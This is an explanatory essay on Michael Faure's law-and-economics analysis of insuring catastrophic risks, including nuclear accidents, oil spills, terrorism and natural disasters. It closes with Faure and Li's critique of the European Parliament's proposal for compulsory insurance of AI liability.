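# Michael Faure on the insurability of catastrophic risks, and what it implies for advanced AI

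## What makes a risk insurable, and when cover should be compulsory

A risk is insurable if an insurer can and will cover it at a price that buyers will pay. House fires and car crashes easily meet this condition. Floods, earthquakes, terrorist attacks and industrial disasters often don't, which leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the loss. Insurability also matters to lawmakers, because a law that makes a firm pay for the harm it causes achieves little if the firm has neither money nor insurance.

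Michael Faure, a professor of law and economics at Maastricht University and Erasmus University Rotterdam, has worked on this problem since around 1990. He uses law and economics, the study of how legal rules change behaviour through incentives, to ask which large risks private insurers can carry and what the law should do about the rest. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists his *The Limits to Insurability from a Law and Economics Perspective* in an October 1995 journal issue devoted largely to insurability. In 2003 he and Ton Hartlief wrote the OECD's *Insurance and Expanding Systemic Risks*, which examines whether disasters, pollution, new technology, health risks and terrorism meet the theoretical conditions for insurance.

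### Pooling and the fair premium

Those conditions are based on pooling. Suppose that 10,000 households each face a 1% chance per year of a fire that costs 100,000 euros. Each household will probably have no fire in a given year, but it could lose 100,000 euros. An insurer of all 10,000 can expect about 100 fires a year, and if the fires are independent, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. With a million households, the typical deviation shrinks from about 10% of the expected total to about 1%. This follows from the law of large numbers, which states that the average loss over many independent risks settles close to its expected value.

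The actuarially fair premium equals the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Here it is 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 euros per household. The insurer then adds a "loading" for its costs and profit.

Pooling works badly for correlated losses, which strike many insured parties at once. If the losses of any two households have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below √ρ times that of a single loss, however many households join. With ρ at 0.1, the minimum in this example is about 3,100 euros per household, three times the fair premium. An insurer of floods or earthquakes therefore needs a great deal of capital to cover losses in a bad year, and holding that capital costs money.

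### What the insurer must know and control

To calculate a premium, an insurer needs a fairly accurate estimate of the probability and size of the loss. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, describe two ways to get one: statistics on past losses, or a model that predicts future ones. Neither may be available for a new technology. If an accident would cost 100 million euros, the fair annual premium is 0.1 million at a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, but 1 million at 1 in 100. An insurer that cannot narrow this range may charge extra or refuse cover. Economists call such uncertainty about the probability or size of a loss insurer ambiguity.

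An experiment by the economist Laure Cabantous gives an idea of how much more insurers charge when they are unsure of a risk's probability. *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (Gollier, 2005) reports that she asked 78 French underwriters to price two risks with the same loss. One had a known probability of 0.2%. The other had a probability of either 0.1% or 0.3%, each equally likely, so its fair premium was the same. The underwriters added an average loading of 35% to the first and 78% to the second. If 35% is their normal loading, the second price fits a probability of about 0.26%, as if they thought 0.3% was four times as likely as 0.1%.

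Faure and his co-authors do not think that ambiguity makes a risk uninsurable, because the insurer can charge a risk premium for it, as far as competition allows. But buyers also have to accept the price. In *Insurability of Damage Caused by Climate Change*, Faure doubts that they will for disaster insurance, since many people assume that the disaster will not happen to them, or see insurance as a poor investment because they may never get anything back.

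Insurability also depends on legal certainty, especially for third-party (liability) insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else. A liability insurer has to predict court decisions as well as accidents. If a legislature or court imposes liability for conduct that was lawful at the time, the insurer will have collected no premium for the risk, set aside no reserve and required no precautions. Faure and colleagues distinguish this from selling broad cover that the insurer knows may include undiscovered hazards. The insurer can charge for that uncertainty, so their main warning is about changes in the legal rule.

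Uncertainty about causation can also make a risk harder to insure. In the litigation over the drug DES, one manufacturer's insurer could have to pay for harm that other manufacturers had caused. Faure prefers proportional liability because it makes risks easier to insure. Under this rule, a defendant that contributed 10% of the risk pays 10% of the loss.

The remaining conditions concern the policyholders. Adverse selection is the tendency of those at highest risk to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Suppose half the firms in an industry have a 1% chance of causing the 100 million loss and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge every firm 2 million. That is twice the fair premium for a safe firm, so safe firms may drop out. If they do, the premium has to rise to 3 million. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once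 someone else bears the loss. An insurer can limit it by using a deductible, which leaves part of the loss with the policyholder, or by watching what the policyholder does and pricing accordingly. French law forbids insurers to base premiums for natural disaster cover on risk, and Gollier notes that many households in France built on land that had been known for centuries to flood.

Both problems are easier to manage in first-party insurance, where the potential victim buys the cover and the insurer pays whether or not anyone is liable. The insurer can examine the property it covers and does not have to predict a future judgment. Faure and colleagues therefore expect it to cope better with unknown risks. Its weakness is low take-up. Faure and Bruggeman (2008) report in *Catastrophic Risks and First-Party Insurance* that only about a third of potential victims of natural disasters have bought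 such cover.

### The judgment-proof problem

Many firms have little reason to insure against the harm they may cause, though the argument so far has assumed that they want to. The economist Steven Shavell analysed why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. Such a party has less to lose than its victims, so it has too little reason to prevent the harm.

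Suppose a firm with assets of 10 million euros could cause harm of 100 million. The firm is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. A precaution costing 0.3 million would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce expected harm by 0.5 million, so the precaution is worth taking for society. But the firm can lose no more than its 10 million, so it skips the precaution, which would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.05 million.

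An insurer that must pay the full 100 million can give the firm a financial reason to take the precaution. If the insurer can observe the precaution, it will charge a fair premium of 0.5 million to a firm that takes it and 1 million to a firm that does not. The firm then saves 0.5 million in premiums by spending 0.3 million on the precaution. The table compares the firm's expected yearly costs, in millions of euros.

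| Situation of the firm | Without precaution | With precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full 100 million | 1.0 | 0.8 | Take it |
| Has 10 million, no insurance | 0.1 | 0.35 | Skip it |
| Full cover, insurer observes care | 1.0 | 0.8 | Take it |
| Full cover, insurer cannot observe care | 1.0 | 1.3 | Skip it |

The second and third rows also explain why cover has to be compulsory. Given the choice, the firm will compare a cost of 0.8 million with insurance to 0.1 million without, and stay uninsured. The last row shows how compulsory cover can weaken the incentive to take care. The insurer assumes the worst and charges 1 million whether or not the firm takes care, and the firm no longer stands to lose even its own 10 million, so it has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes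 that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to dilute incentives when they cannot. He adds that such requirements may shut out parties with few assets whose activities are worthwhile.

The effect of insolvency on care also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an injurer that takes the care the law requires owes nothing. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, gives the example of an injurer that owns 200,000 and may cause harm of 1,000,000. The right level of care costs 10,000. Under strict liability, the injurer treats the accident as a loss of 200,000 and spends only 2,000 on care, the right amount for an accident of that size. Under negligence, it spends the full 10,000 because it then avoids liability. Faure concludes that under negligence, insolvency is a problem only when care costs more than the injurer owns.

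That conclusion overstates how well negligence works when accidents are rare. Faure's example gives no probability, but a careless injurer's expected loss is its assets multiplied by the chance of losing them. In the 100 million accident example, a careless firm with 10 million in assets faces an expected loss of 0.1 million. Care would cost 0.3 million, so the firm skips it under negligence as well as under strict liability. It would take care under negligence once its assets passed 30 million, but under strict liability only once they passed 60 million. Negligence therefore does better between those two figures, and neither rule works below 30 million.

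Other economists dispute even this ranking. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money rather than effort, and *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) rejects the usual view for most cases. Faure concedes in a footnote that insolvency may even lead to too much precaution under certain assumptions. The more robust point is that liability alone deters poorly when the possible harm far exceeds the assets of whoever causes it.

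### When to compel, and what can go wrong

Faure accepts two grounds for compulsory liability insurance, ignorance and insolvency. Drivers, for example, may underestimate what an accident would cost them. He considers ignorance the weaker ground, since the obvious remedy is information. On the ground of insolvency, he criticises the European Union's 2004 Environmental Liability Directive, which introduced strict liability for listed dangerous activities but let member states decide whether to require insurance or minimum assets. He does not treat concern for victims as a separate ground. If a government is mainly worried that victims will go unpaid, he thinks compulsory first-party cover is more logical, for example against floods, where there is often nobody to sue.

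Most of Faure's 2006 paper is about how compulsory insurance can go wrong. He argues that compulsion makes sense only if insurers can control moral hazard, and that legislators tend to take away their means of doing so. They forbid deductibles, or make insurers pay victims even when the policyholder has broken the terms of the policy. Faure cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found that compulsory car insurance in the United States increased traffic deaths. He also opposes requiring insurers to accept every applicant, because turning away dangerous firms is one of their main controls.

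Compulsory insurance also depends on cover being available. Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 required operators of hazardous installations to hold insurance or other guarantees, but ran into problems because the duty depended on insurers' willingness to offer cover. The American Oil Pollution Act of the same year imposed a comparable duty, and the market developed new products to meet it. Faure attributes the difference to stronger competition among American insurers than among German ones. The contrast suggests that insurability can depend on the insurance market as well as on the risk itself, and Faure warns that what insurers tell governments about insurability is not always reliable.

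Faure's last worry is political. If no firm may operate without a policy, insurers in effect decide which firms operate. He accepts insurers policing their clients' safety but objects to their having the power to close clients down. This concerns him most in a concentrated market, where insurers also have an interest in lobbying for compulsory cover because it guarantees them customers.

Faure instead recommends a duty to provide financial security, meaning any proof that a party can pay for harm, such as insurance, a guarantee, a deposit or a mutual pool. The authority that licenses the activity would set the amount case by case and check that the security is sound. Where insurers cannot observe how much care a party takes, he follows Shavell in suggesting that requiring a minimum level of assets may work better than requiring insurance. He would impose any such duty only where an activity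 may cause serious damage and that damage could leave the responsible party insolvent, a test he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance* (2022), written with Shu Li.

### Gollier's objection

In *Towards an Economic Theory of the Limits of Insurability* (2001), Christian Gollier, an economist at the University of Toulouse, calls the usual actuarial view of insurability "too narrow". On that view, a risk is insurable if its losses are neither too large nor too correlated, its probability is not too low, the law is stable and someone can estimate the distribution. Yet Lloyd's of London insured against somebody capturing the Loch Ness monster, and ordinary insurers covered the European satellite launcher Ariane V when it had no track record. Nobody sells insurance against divorce or a missed promotion, though the law of large numbers would apply to both.

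Gollier defines a risk as uninsurable if, in the given economic environment, no transfer of it would benefit both buyer and seller. Under this definition, even a very large risk can be insurable. He puts the worst earthquake in San Francisco at 100 billion dollars, which is about 400 dollars for each American if the whole country shares it. A risk with unclear odds can also be insurable. If buyer and insurer dislike the ambiguity equally, the buyer's willingness to pay rises along with the premium and the sale can go ahead. The sale fails when the insurer dislikes ambiguity more, which Gollier suspects happens because companies punish underwriters for charging too little and hardly notice when they charge too much.

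This means that Faure's requirement of a predictable probability cannot be a strict condition of insurability. Instead, the harder the probability is to estimate, the more cover costs and the fewer buyers it attracts. Faure had already largely accepted this view. He accepts the risk premium as a remedy for ambiguity, and in the climate commentary he cites Gollier and treats supply and demand as conditions of insurability in their own right.

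The rest of the framework holds up well, because Gollier relies on much of it himself. He counts adverse selection and moral hazard among the main reasons why markets fail. He also states the judgment-proof problem more sharply. A firm that can lose no more than its assets has something like a free option, because it keeps the gains from a gamble and leaves the worst losses to others. If it is indifferent to risk as such, it will never choose to insure, even at the fair premium. This strengthens Faure's case for compulsory cover, though Gollier observes that most compulsory schemes have charged flat premiums, which do nothing to improve safety.

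Gollier's counterexamples also have limits. A rocket and its satellite have a known value, so an insurer that misjudges the probability still knows the most it can lose. Liability for an industrial catastrophe has no maximum unless the policy or the law sets one. A country can bear a loss of $400 per person, but an insurer can't collect that money after the event, so it needs reserves beforehand. Gollier explains that large reserves are hard to keep because managers with plenty of cash grow less efficient and the cash attracts takeover bids. For the top layer of catastrophic losses, he turns to the state as reinsurer of last resort.

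## Nuclear accidents, oil spills and terrorism: caps, pools and state reinsurance

States have backed private insurers in this way since the start of commercial nuclear power. When companies planned the first reactors in the 1950s, insurers could cover only a small part of what the worst accident might cost. Governments in Western Europe and the United States made reactor operators strictly liable and required them to hold insurance. But they also set a liability cap, a legal limit on what the operator had to pay, and promised public money for damage above it.

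The European rules come from the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) compares them with the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Paris Convention set the operator's liability at about $25 million (at 2008 exchange rates), though some countries chose a higher amount. The Brussels Convention raised the total to $493 million by adding money first from the state where the reactor stood and then from all member states together. The American law began with $60 million of private insurance and $500 million of government money.

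### Why Faure calls the cap a subsidy

Before the 2004 treaty amendments, French law capped the operator's liability at 91 million euros. In an accident costing 10 billion euros, the operator would have paid less than 1% of the damage. The operator resembles a judgment-proof firm, except that its liability is limited by law rather than by a lack of money. Faure calls this a subsidy because the operator escapes a cost that it imposes on others. The state's layer adds to the subsidy, since the operator pays nothing for it.

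He expects that, as a result, nuclear electricity will be too cheap compared with other sources, operators will have too little reason to prevent accidents, and many victims will go uncompensated.

Faure and Fiore (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, estimate what the subsidy was worth to EDF, the French operator. They define it as the extra amount that EDF would have to pay each year to insure its whole risk. Their calculation assumes that:

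- a reactor core melts with a yearly probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000;
- 19% of meltdowns lead to a major release of radioactivity;
- a major accident costs between 10 and 100 billion euros.

Under the old caps, this gives a yearly subsidy of 0.14 to 3.3 million euros per reactor, or 8.12 to 191.4 million for all of France. (Faure and Fiore write that France had 59 reactors, but their totals match 58.) Under the higher caps agreed in 2004, the national total falls to between 1.1 and 162.4 million.

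These figures are very rough. With a meltdown probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and damage of 10 billion euros, the expected loss from meltdowns can't exceed 10,000 euros per reactor per year, yet the lowest estimate is 140,000. The difference presumably comes from the curve Fiore fitted to spread the probability over accidents of different sizes. The calculation also leaves out accidents caused by human error, natural disasters or hostilities, because Faure and Fiore think nobody can assign them a probability. That would exclude Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled the plant, and probably Chernobyl, where operators' mistakes played a large part. American estimates are no more reliable. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the cumulative subsidy under Price-Anderson at $111 billion by 1988, and two other economists replied that this was at least four times too high.

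It is also unclear how much the cap reduces safety, since an operator stands to lose its reactor in an accident and nuclear regulators are stricter than those of most industries. Faure and Fiore concede that regulation may make up for capped liability, but they still want liability to play a part because operators know more about their own plants than regulators do. Neither study compares the safety records of operators with high and low caps.

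### The case for caps

The official commentary on the Paris Convention defended the cap by arguing that unlimited liability could ruin an operator without adding much to what victims receive. Governments therefore tied the cap to the amount insurers could cover. They also wanted to help a young industry.

Faure replies that the industry is no longer young. A committee of the US Congress took the same view in 1975, when it argued that nuclear companies should take over the government's share. Faure also does not think that full liability would ruin the industry. The highest estimate of the French subsidy was about 11% of EDF's average annual profit, and passing it on to customers would have raised the cost of a kilowatt-hour by less than 2%.

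This shows that EDF could have afforded a premium of that size, but not that anyone would have sold it the cover. When the 2004 amendments raised the operator's minimum liability to 700 million euros, operators had trouble finding insurance even for that amount. Faure and Vanden Borre give this as one reason why the amendments were still not in force in 2008. They took effect on 1 January 2022.

A government can, however, limit the cover an operator must hold without limiting the operator's liability. German law made operators liable without limit but required financial security of only 2.5 billion euros. Insurance provided 256 million of this, and the operators jointly guaranteed the rest. Japan has no cap on liability either, but the government still provided money after the Fukushima accident in 2011, because the operator, TEPCO, could not pay all the victims. The government advanced the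 money through a public body, which recovers it from TEPCO and other nuclear operators over many years.

### Who else should be liable

Faure also objects to channelling, which directs liability to one party. Under the Paris Convention, victims can sue only the operator, and the operator generally cannot recover the money from anyone else. A company that supplied a defective part therefore owes the victims nothing. The United States pressed for this rule to protect American firms that exported reactors to Europe.

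Under channelling, victims know whom to sue, and the courts avoid a tangle of claims between the operator and its suppliers. Faure and Vanden Borre doubt that these advantages outweigh the loss of incentives for everyone else who affects the risk. They prefer the American system of "economic channelling", in which victims may sue a supplier but the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable. For example, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a single law firm represented the operator, the designer and the builder.

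The American rule probably does less for prevention than they suggest. If the operator's policy pays the damages the supplier owes, the supplier risks little more than it would under the Paris Convention, unless the insurer can later recover the money from the supplier. The better argument for the American rule is that it achieves most of the savings in legal costs without abolishing the supplier's liability.

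### The American pool

The United States dealt with the limited supply of insurance by making reactor operators cover one another. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with retrospective premiums, which operators pay only after an accident. By 1982 no public money was left in the scheme. Under the terms set in 2005, each operator carried $300 million of insurance. If the damage exceeded that amount, every operator in the country owed up to $95.8 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs. With 104 reactors, the insurance and premiums together came to $10.76 billion.

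Faure and Vanden Borre compare the US and French systems by imagining an accident that causes $7 billion of damage. In the United States, the operator's insurer pays the first $300 million. The operators of 104 reactors share the other $6.7 billion, which comes to about $64.4 million per reactor. Since no reactor owes more than $15 million a year, they pay $15 million per reactor for four years and about $4.4 million in the fifth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advances the money so victims do not have to wait. In France, about 350 million euros would have been available in total, some 8% of the damage.

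| Who bears the $7 billion (2008 rules) | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own cover | $300 million | $143 million |
| All reactors together | $6.7 billion | Nothing |
| Governments | Nothing | About $413 million |
| Victims | Nothing | About $6.4 billion |

The compensation available is still far less than the worst nuclear accidents could cost. The amended European treaties provide for 1.5 billion euros, of which up to 800 million is public money. Since 2024 American operators have had to carry $500 million of insurance, and they can owe about $166 million more for each reactor, which brings the total across all reactors to over $16 billion. Faure and Vanden Borre cite damage estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion, and in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion, including work on the plant itself.

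Another weakness of the pool is that its retrospective premium does not reward safety directly, since every reactor owes the same amount however well its operator runs it. The insurance layer does reward safety to some extent, because American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the policies, lowers the premium by up to 20% or raises it by up to 30% according to an engineering rating of each reactor. For the pool, Faure and Vanden Borre rely on operators watching one another, since each has to help pay for the others' accidents.

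Nobody can be sure the operators could pay, either. The regulator believed they could, but Congress's audit office declined to endorse that view when it examined the scheme in 2004. A serious accident might also lead the government to shut other reactors, as happened in Japan after 2011. Operators would then owe their contributions just as their income fell.

Faure and Vanden Borre would nevertheless like Europe to copy the pool. Nine Western European countries had 135 reactors between them, so 10 million euros per reactor would have raised 1.35 billion. The nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer objects that operators in different countries do not see themselves as sharing a risk, and that forcing German companies to pay for other companies' accidents might violate their property rights. He favours a voluntary pool, but Faure and Vanden Borre want a compulsory one because companies could leave or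 change a voluntary pool before victims needed the money. They accept that a compulsory pool would require comparable safety standards and a European nuclear regulator, which does not exist.

### Sharing a risk without knowing its probability

An insurer must estimate the probability of a loss because it sets its price in advance, but parties who agree to split their losses afterwards do not need to. The Swedish economist Göran Skogh was early to explain this advantage of retrospective premiums. Faure and Porrini (2017), in *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy*, retell an example from Skogh and Hong Wu about two shipowners with similar ships, crews and routes, at a time when nobody sells insurance.

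Suppose two shipowners each have a ship worth L that sinks with probability p, and the two losses are independent. An owner who stays alone loses L with probability p. If the owners split all losses equally, each loses L only when both ships sink, with probability p², and L/2 when exactly one sinks, with probability 2p(1 − p). Each owner's expected loss is still pL, but the variance of the loss falls by half, from p(1 − p)L² to p(1 − p)L²/2. This is true for any p between 0 and 1, so two owners who dislike risk both gain from sharing even if they don't know p.

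The two owners do have to believe that p is about the same for both of them, or adverse selection may drive the safer owner away. In Skogh and Wu's story, the pool therefore admits only owners with similar ships and crews. Later it becomes something like an insurance company, collecting payments in advance, setting safety rules and adjusting members' shares as it learns who is riskier.

Skogh's argument also holds only if the losses are at least partly independent and the members can pay. Sharing brings no benefit if both ships always sink in the same storm. It also doesn't help outsiders unless the members are liable for the harm they cause. In 1992, Faure and Skogh applied the idea to reactors by proposing a treaty under which all nuclear plants in the member states would share the cost of an accident at any of them.

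### Oil spills and self-insurance

Shipowners have pooled their liabilities since the nineteenth century through protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by their members. Members pay contributions in advance and may have to pay more after a bad year. The main clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share large claims among themselves and buy reinsurance jointly, which lets them offer cover of up to $1 billion for an oil spill. *In the Aftermath of the Disaster* (Faure, 2016) presents the clubs and the Price-Anderson pool as alternatives to public funding.

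The treaties on oil spills from tankers also cap the shipowner's liability. Above the cap, the money comes from a fund that companies receiving oil by sea pay into, rather than from taxpayers. This avoids one of Faure's objections to the European nuclear treaties, but the cap remains, and a levy on each tonne of oil does not directly reward the use of safer ships. Faure concludes that many international liability treaties do too little to reduce the risk of disasters and that some have perverse effects.

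Some companies do not need a pool because they are rich enough to bear their own losses. Many of them use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. BP had long chosen not to buy outside insurance for very large losses, and its captive covered only up to $700 million per event. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the spill cost BP more than $60 billion. American law capped its liability for economic damage at $75 million on top of the clean-up costs, but BP agreed to pay legitimate claims above the cap.

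BP could pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world. A small firm drilling the same well would have gone bankrupt, leaving most of the victims and the government to bear the losses. Self-insurance can therefore count as financial security only if somebody checks that the company's assets are large enough and will still be there after an accident. With self-insurance, no outside insurer inspects the company's safety measures or charges more for poor ones, although a company that expects to pay in full has its own reason to take care.

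### When the state acts as reinsurer

Victims of terrorist attacks and natural disasters depend mostly on first-party insurance, which insurers may refuse to sell if the losses could bankrupt them. Insurers around the world withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many governments responded with a state backstop, meaning public money or state reinsurance for losses above what private insurers bear.

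Bruggeman, Faure and Fiore (2010), in *The Government as Reinsurer of Catastrophic Risks?*, set five conditions for such schemes:

- **Market failure.** Private insurers must be unable to provide enough cover. Governments should be wary of taking insurers' word for this, since it may suit them to have the state take over part of the risk.
- **Risk-based premiums.** The state should charge for its cover, and charge more for higher risks. Otherwise it provides a subsidy and gives nobody a reason to reduce the danger.
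- **Stimulation of private solutions.** State cover should not be so cheap or generous that private cover never develops.
- **Freedom of choice.** Insurers should be able to buy reinsurance elsewhere.
- **Temporary character.** The scheme should end once the private market has recovered.

They test these conditions on three reinsurance schemes and on the California Earthquake Authority, which insures homeowners directly. The table gives their verdicts.

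| Condition | French natural disaster scheme | US terrorism scheme | Dutch crop scheme | California Earthquake Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market failure | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Risk-based premiums | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Stimulates private solutions | No | Partly | No | No |
| Freedom of choice | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Temporary | No | Partly | No | No |

The American scheme dates from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the terms that applied in 2010, an insurer first paid losses equal to 20% of the previous year's premium income, and the government then paid 85% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in losses would have paid $320 million and the government $680 million. Insurers pay nothing for this in advance, though the government can recover some of its costs afterwards. Congress meant the scheme to last a few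 years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently in 2019, until the end of 2027. Congress has also made insurers bear a larger share over time, which is why Bruggeman and colleagues give the scheme some credit for stimulating private cover.

In France, the state-owned reinsurer CCR offers unlimited cover for natural disasters because the government guarantees its debts. No private company can compete with that. Insurers kept many of their good risks and passed the bad ones to CCR, and in 1999 the government had to put 457 million euros into CCR to keep it solvent.

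The Dutch scheme insures farmers against heavy rain. Farmers had lacked this cover mainly because Dutch insurers agreed in the 1950s not to sell it, and kept refusing after European pressure ended the cartel. The state charges 0.1% of the insured value, regardless of the risk. California's earthquake premiums largely reflect risk, but many homeowners find them too high. The share of Californians with earthquake cover from any insurer fell from 33% in 1996 to 13% in 2007.

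None of the schemes meets all five conditions, perhaps partly because the conditions conflict. If private insurers stay away because nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, the state will struggle to set a risk-based premium too, as Bruggeman and colleagues acknowledge. The French case suggests that the state also suffers from adverse selection when insurers can choose which risks to pass on and the state's prices do not fully reflect the danger. In California, risk-based premiums seem to have driven away many of the people the scheme was meant to protect.

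Some economists think governments should stay out of reinsurance. Anne Gron and Alan Sykes argue that cheap state cover discourages private insurers, and they would rather governments compensate victims after a disaster. Bruggeman and colleagues admit that their four cases partly support the critics. They still prefer state reinsurance to such compensation, because private insurers can at least charge different customers different premiums, whereas people who expect free help have less reason to buy insurance or protect their homes.

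Relief after the event can also be expensive and uneven. Bruggeman, Faure and Heldt report in *Insurance Against Catastrophe* that Germany paid 8.1 billion euros after the river Elbe flooded in 2002. The Dutch state gave about 150,000 euros to each victim of a café fire in Volendam, but 120,000 to each victim of a fireworks explosion in Enschede.

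## Faure and Li on insuring AI liability in Europe

European lawmakers took up compulsory insurance for artificial intelligence before any large accident forced them to. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a formal request that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, propose rules on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Parliament passed it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

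The rules would have applied to operators, including the business that uses a system and, in some cases, the company that keeps supplying its data, features and technical support. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have had to hold liability insurance, as car owners do. A system counted as high-risk if it acted autonomously and had a significant potential to cause harm in a way that was "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Operators of other systems would have been liable only for fault, but would have had to prove that they had taken proper care.

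The draft regulation attached to the request also capped liability. An operator would have owed at most 2 million euros for deaths and injuries from one operation of a high-risk system, and 1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. If 20 people had each lost 200,000 euros through injuries, they would have shared the 2 million and recovered half their losses.

The Parliament admitted that insurers lacked the data to design suitable policies. It still rejected a publicly funded scheme to fill the gaps, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and models.

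### The restaurant robot

Faure and Shu Li, a legal scholar then at the University of Helsinki, replied in 2022. They imagine a robot that carries plates in an expensive restaurant. If it collapses, it may ruin the food and the carpet, a first-party loss that the restaurant can insure or bear itself. It may also fall on a guest, spoil her Chanel dress and burn her skin. She could claim damages, so somebody may need liability insurance.

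Who needs it depends on why the robot collapsed. The developer would probably be liable for a mistake in the software. The restaurant would probably be liable if it ignored the instructions or used the robot for something it was not built to do. An insurer pricing the restaurant's policy therefore has to predict how courts will divide liability as well as how often such accidents happen. The European liability rules were still under debate in 2022, and Faure and Li thought that this uncertainty alone could seriously endanger insurability.

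Some of the proposals would have made prediction even harder. One would have removed the "development risk defence", which frees a producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. Another would have made operators pay for some immaterial harm, for example when an advertising system discriminates against a user. In Erasmus School of Law's *In conversation with Shu Li*, Li contrasts this with cars, for which insurers have data and clear risk profiles. He observes that an injured person may be able to prove an injury, but it is much less clear how to put a figure on a discriminatory outcome.

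The insurer also needs to know how careful its customers are. A restaurant that skips software updates is a worse risk than one that installs them, but checking may cost more than the policy is worth. If the insurer cannot tell the two apart, it faces adverse selection and moral hazard. Faure and Li expected "considerable reluctance" among insurers, which would leave few companies offering cover and make premiums high.

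### High risk does not mean insolvency

The European Parliament wanted to require insurance for any AI system that was dangerous enough. Faure and Li instead apply Faure's usual test, which asks whether the harm could be serious and leave the liable party insolvent. Their counterexample is recruitment software, which the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classed as high-risk. Software that unfairly rejects applicants may offend their dignity, but it is unlikely to bankrupt the employer.

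The example does not quite fit the Parliament's proposal, which had its own definition of high risk and might never have listed recruitment software. The draft would also have required the Commission to consider how many people a system could harm and the total value of the damage, which covers half of Faure's test.

The Parliament's rule left out the operator's assets, however, so it would have treated a small restaurant and a large hotel chain alike. Suppose the robot burns several guests and their claims come to 1 million euros. A restaurant with assets of 200,000 euros can't pay in full, so it has too little reason to maintain the robot properly. A hotel chain worth 500 million euros can pay, and stands to lose the full million.

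Motor insurance also treats rich and poor drivers alike, and a rule that depends on each operator's wealth would cost more to administer. Faure and Li's proposal reduces this problem by letting operators choose how to prove they can pay, so the hotel chain could rely on its own reserves if the authorities checked them.

### How they would design a duty

Faure and Li find it striking that the Parliament accepted only insurance. According to them, no international treaty that requires financial security limits it to insurance. The EU's 2009 directive on storing carbon dioxide underground also accepts alternatives, and the Commission's guidance lists options such as bank guarantees, escrow accounts and letters of credit. If only insurance counted, an AI application that no insurer wanted to cover would disappear from the market, along with its benefits.

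Faure and Li think a risk-sharing agreement may work better than insurance for some AI risks, as it does for shipowners. Many hospitals already share the cost of malpractice claims because they can monitor one another more easily than an insurer can. Hospitals could do the same for fatal mistakes in AI-assisted diagnosis, if the hospital is at fault and not the developer. But such a pool would spread little risk if all its members used the same faulty software, because their losses would be correlated.

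Under the Parliament's plan, several operators might each have had to insure the same robot, and the injured guest could have claimed the whole sum from any of them. Faure and Li would require only the party that controls the activity to insure, and they take motor insurance as their model. Cars on European roads must have liability cover, and a victim can claim directly from the car's insurer. If faulty software caused the crash, the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the developer. The same rules already apply to self-driving cars, so the victim does not have to work out whether the owner, the developer or the road manager was to blame.

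Unlike the nuclear treaties, this arrangement leaves the other parties liable. But it prevents the insurer from refusing to pay a victim because the policyholder broke the terms of the policy, a rule Faure had criticised in 2006. The model also depends on cover being available, and Faure and Li concede that insurers might refuse to insure fully autonomous cars, or charge so much that nobody could use them.

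Faure and Li see no need to combine the duty to provide financial security with a liability cap, since a government can limit the amount of security required without capping liability, as Germany did for nuclear reactors. An insurer providing that security would still know the most it could lose.

Finally, Faure and Li warn against reversing the burden of proof for causation. Normally the injured guest has to show that the robot caused her injury, but some European proposals would have eased or reversed this burden because AI systems are so opaque. Faure and Li can accept a reversal for negligence, though it might come close to strict liability. With causation, the developer or operator may be just as unable as the victim to reconstruct what happened. That party would then pay for harm it had not caused, and the risk could become uninsurable.

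"Uninsurable" may be too strong a word for the restaurant robot. Suppose that 100 guests a year each claim 10,000 euros after an injury near a robot, and that robots caused 60 of the injuries. If nobody can disprove causation, insurers pay 1 million euros instead of 600,000. They can cover the extra 400,000 through premiums once they know roughly how many claims to expect. The risk of being uninsurable is greater where the number of possible claimants has no natural limit. Anyone who never saw a job advertisement could blame the algorithm that distributed it, whereas only people in the room can blame a restaurant robot. Faure and Li suggest that a guarantee fund may have to compensate victims who cannot identify which AI application harmed them.

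### The law in December 2026

The Parliament's insurance duty never became law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that dealt mainly with evidence and would not have required anyone to buy insurance. It would have let courts presume certain facts in the victim's favour and order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop even this proposal, and it published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records.

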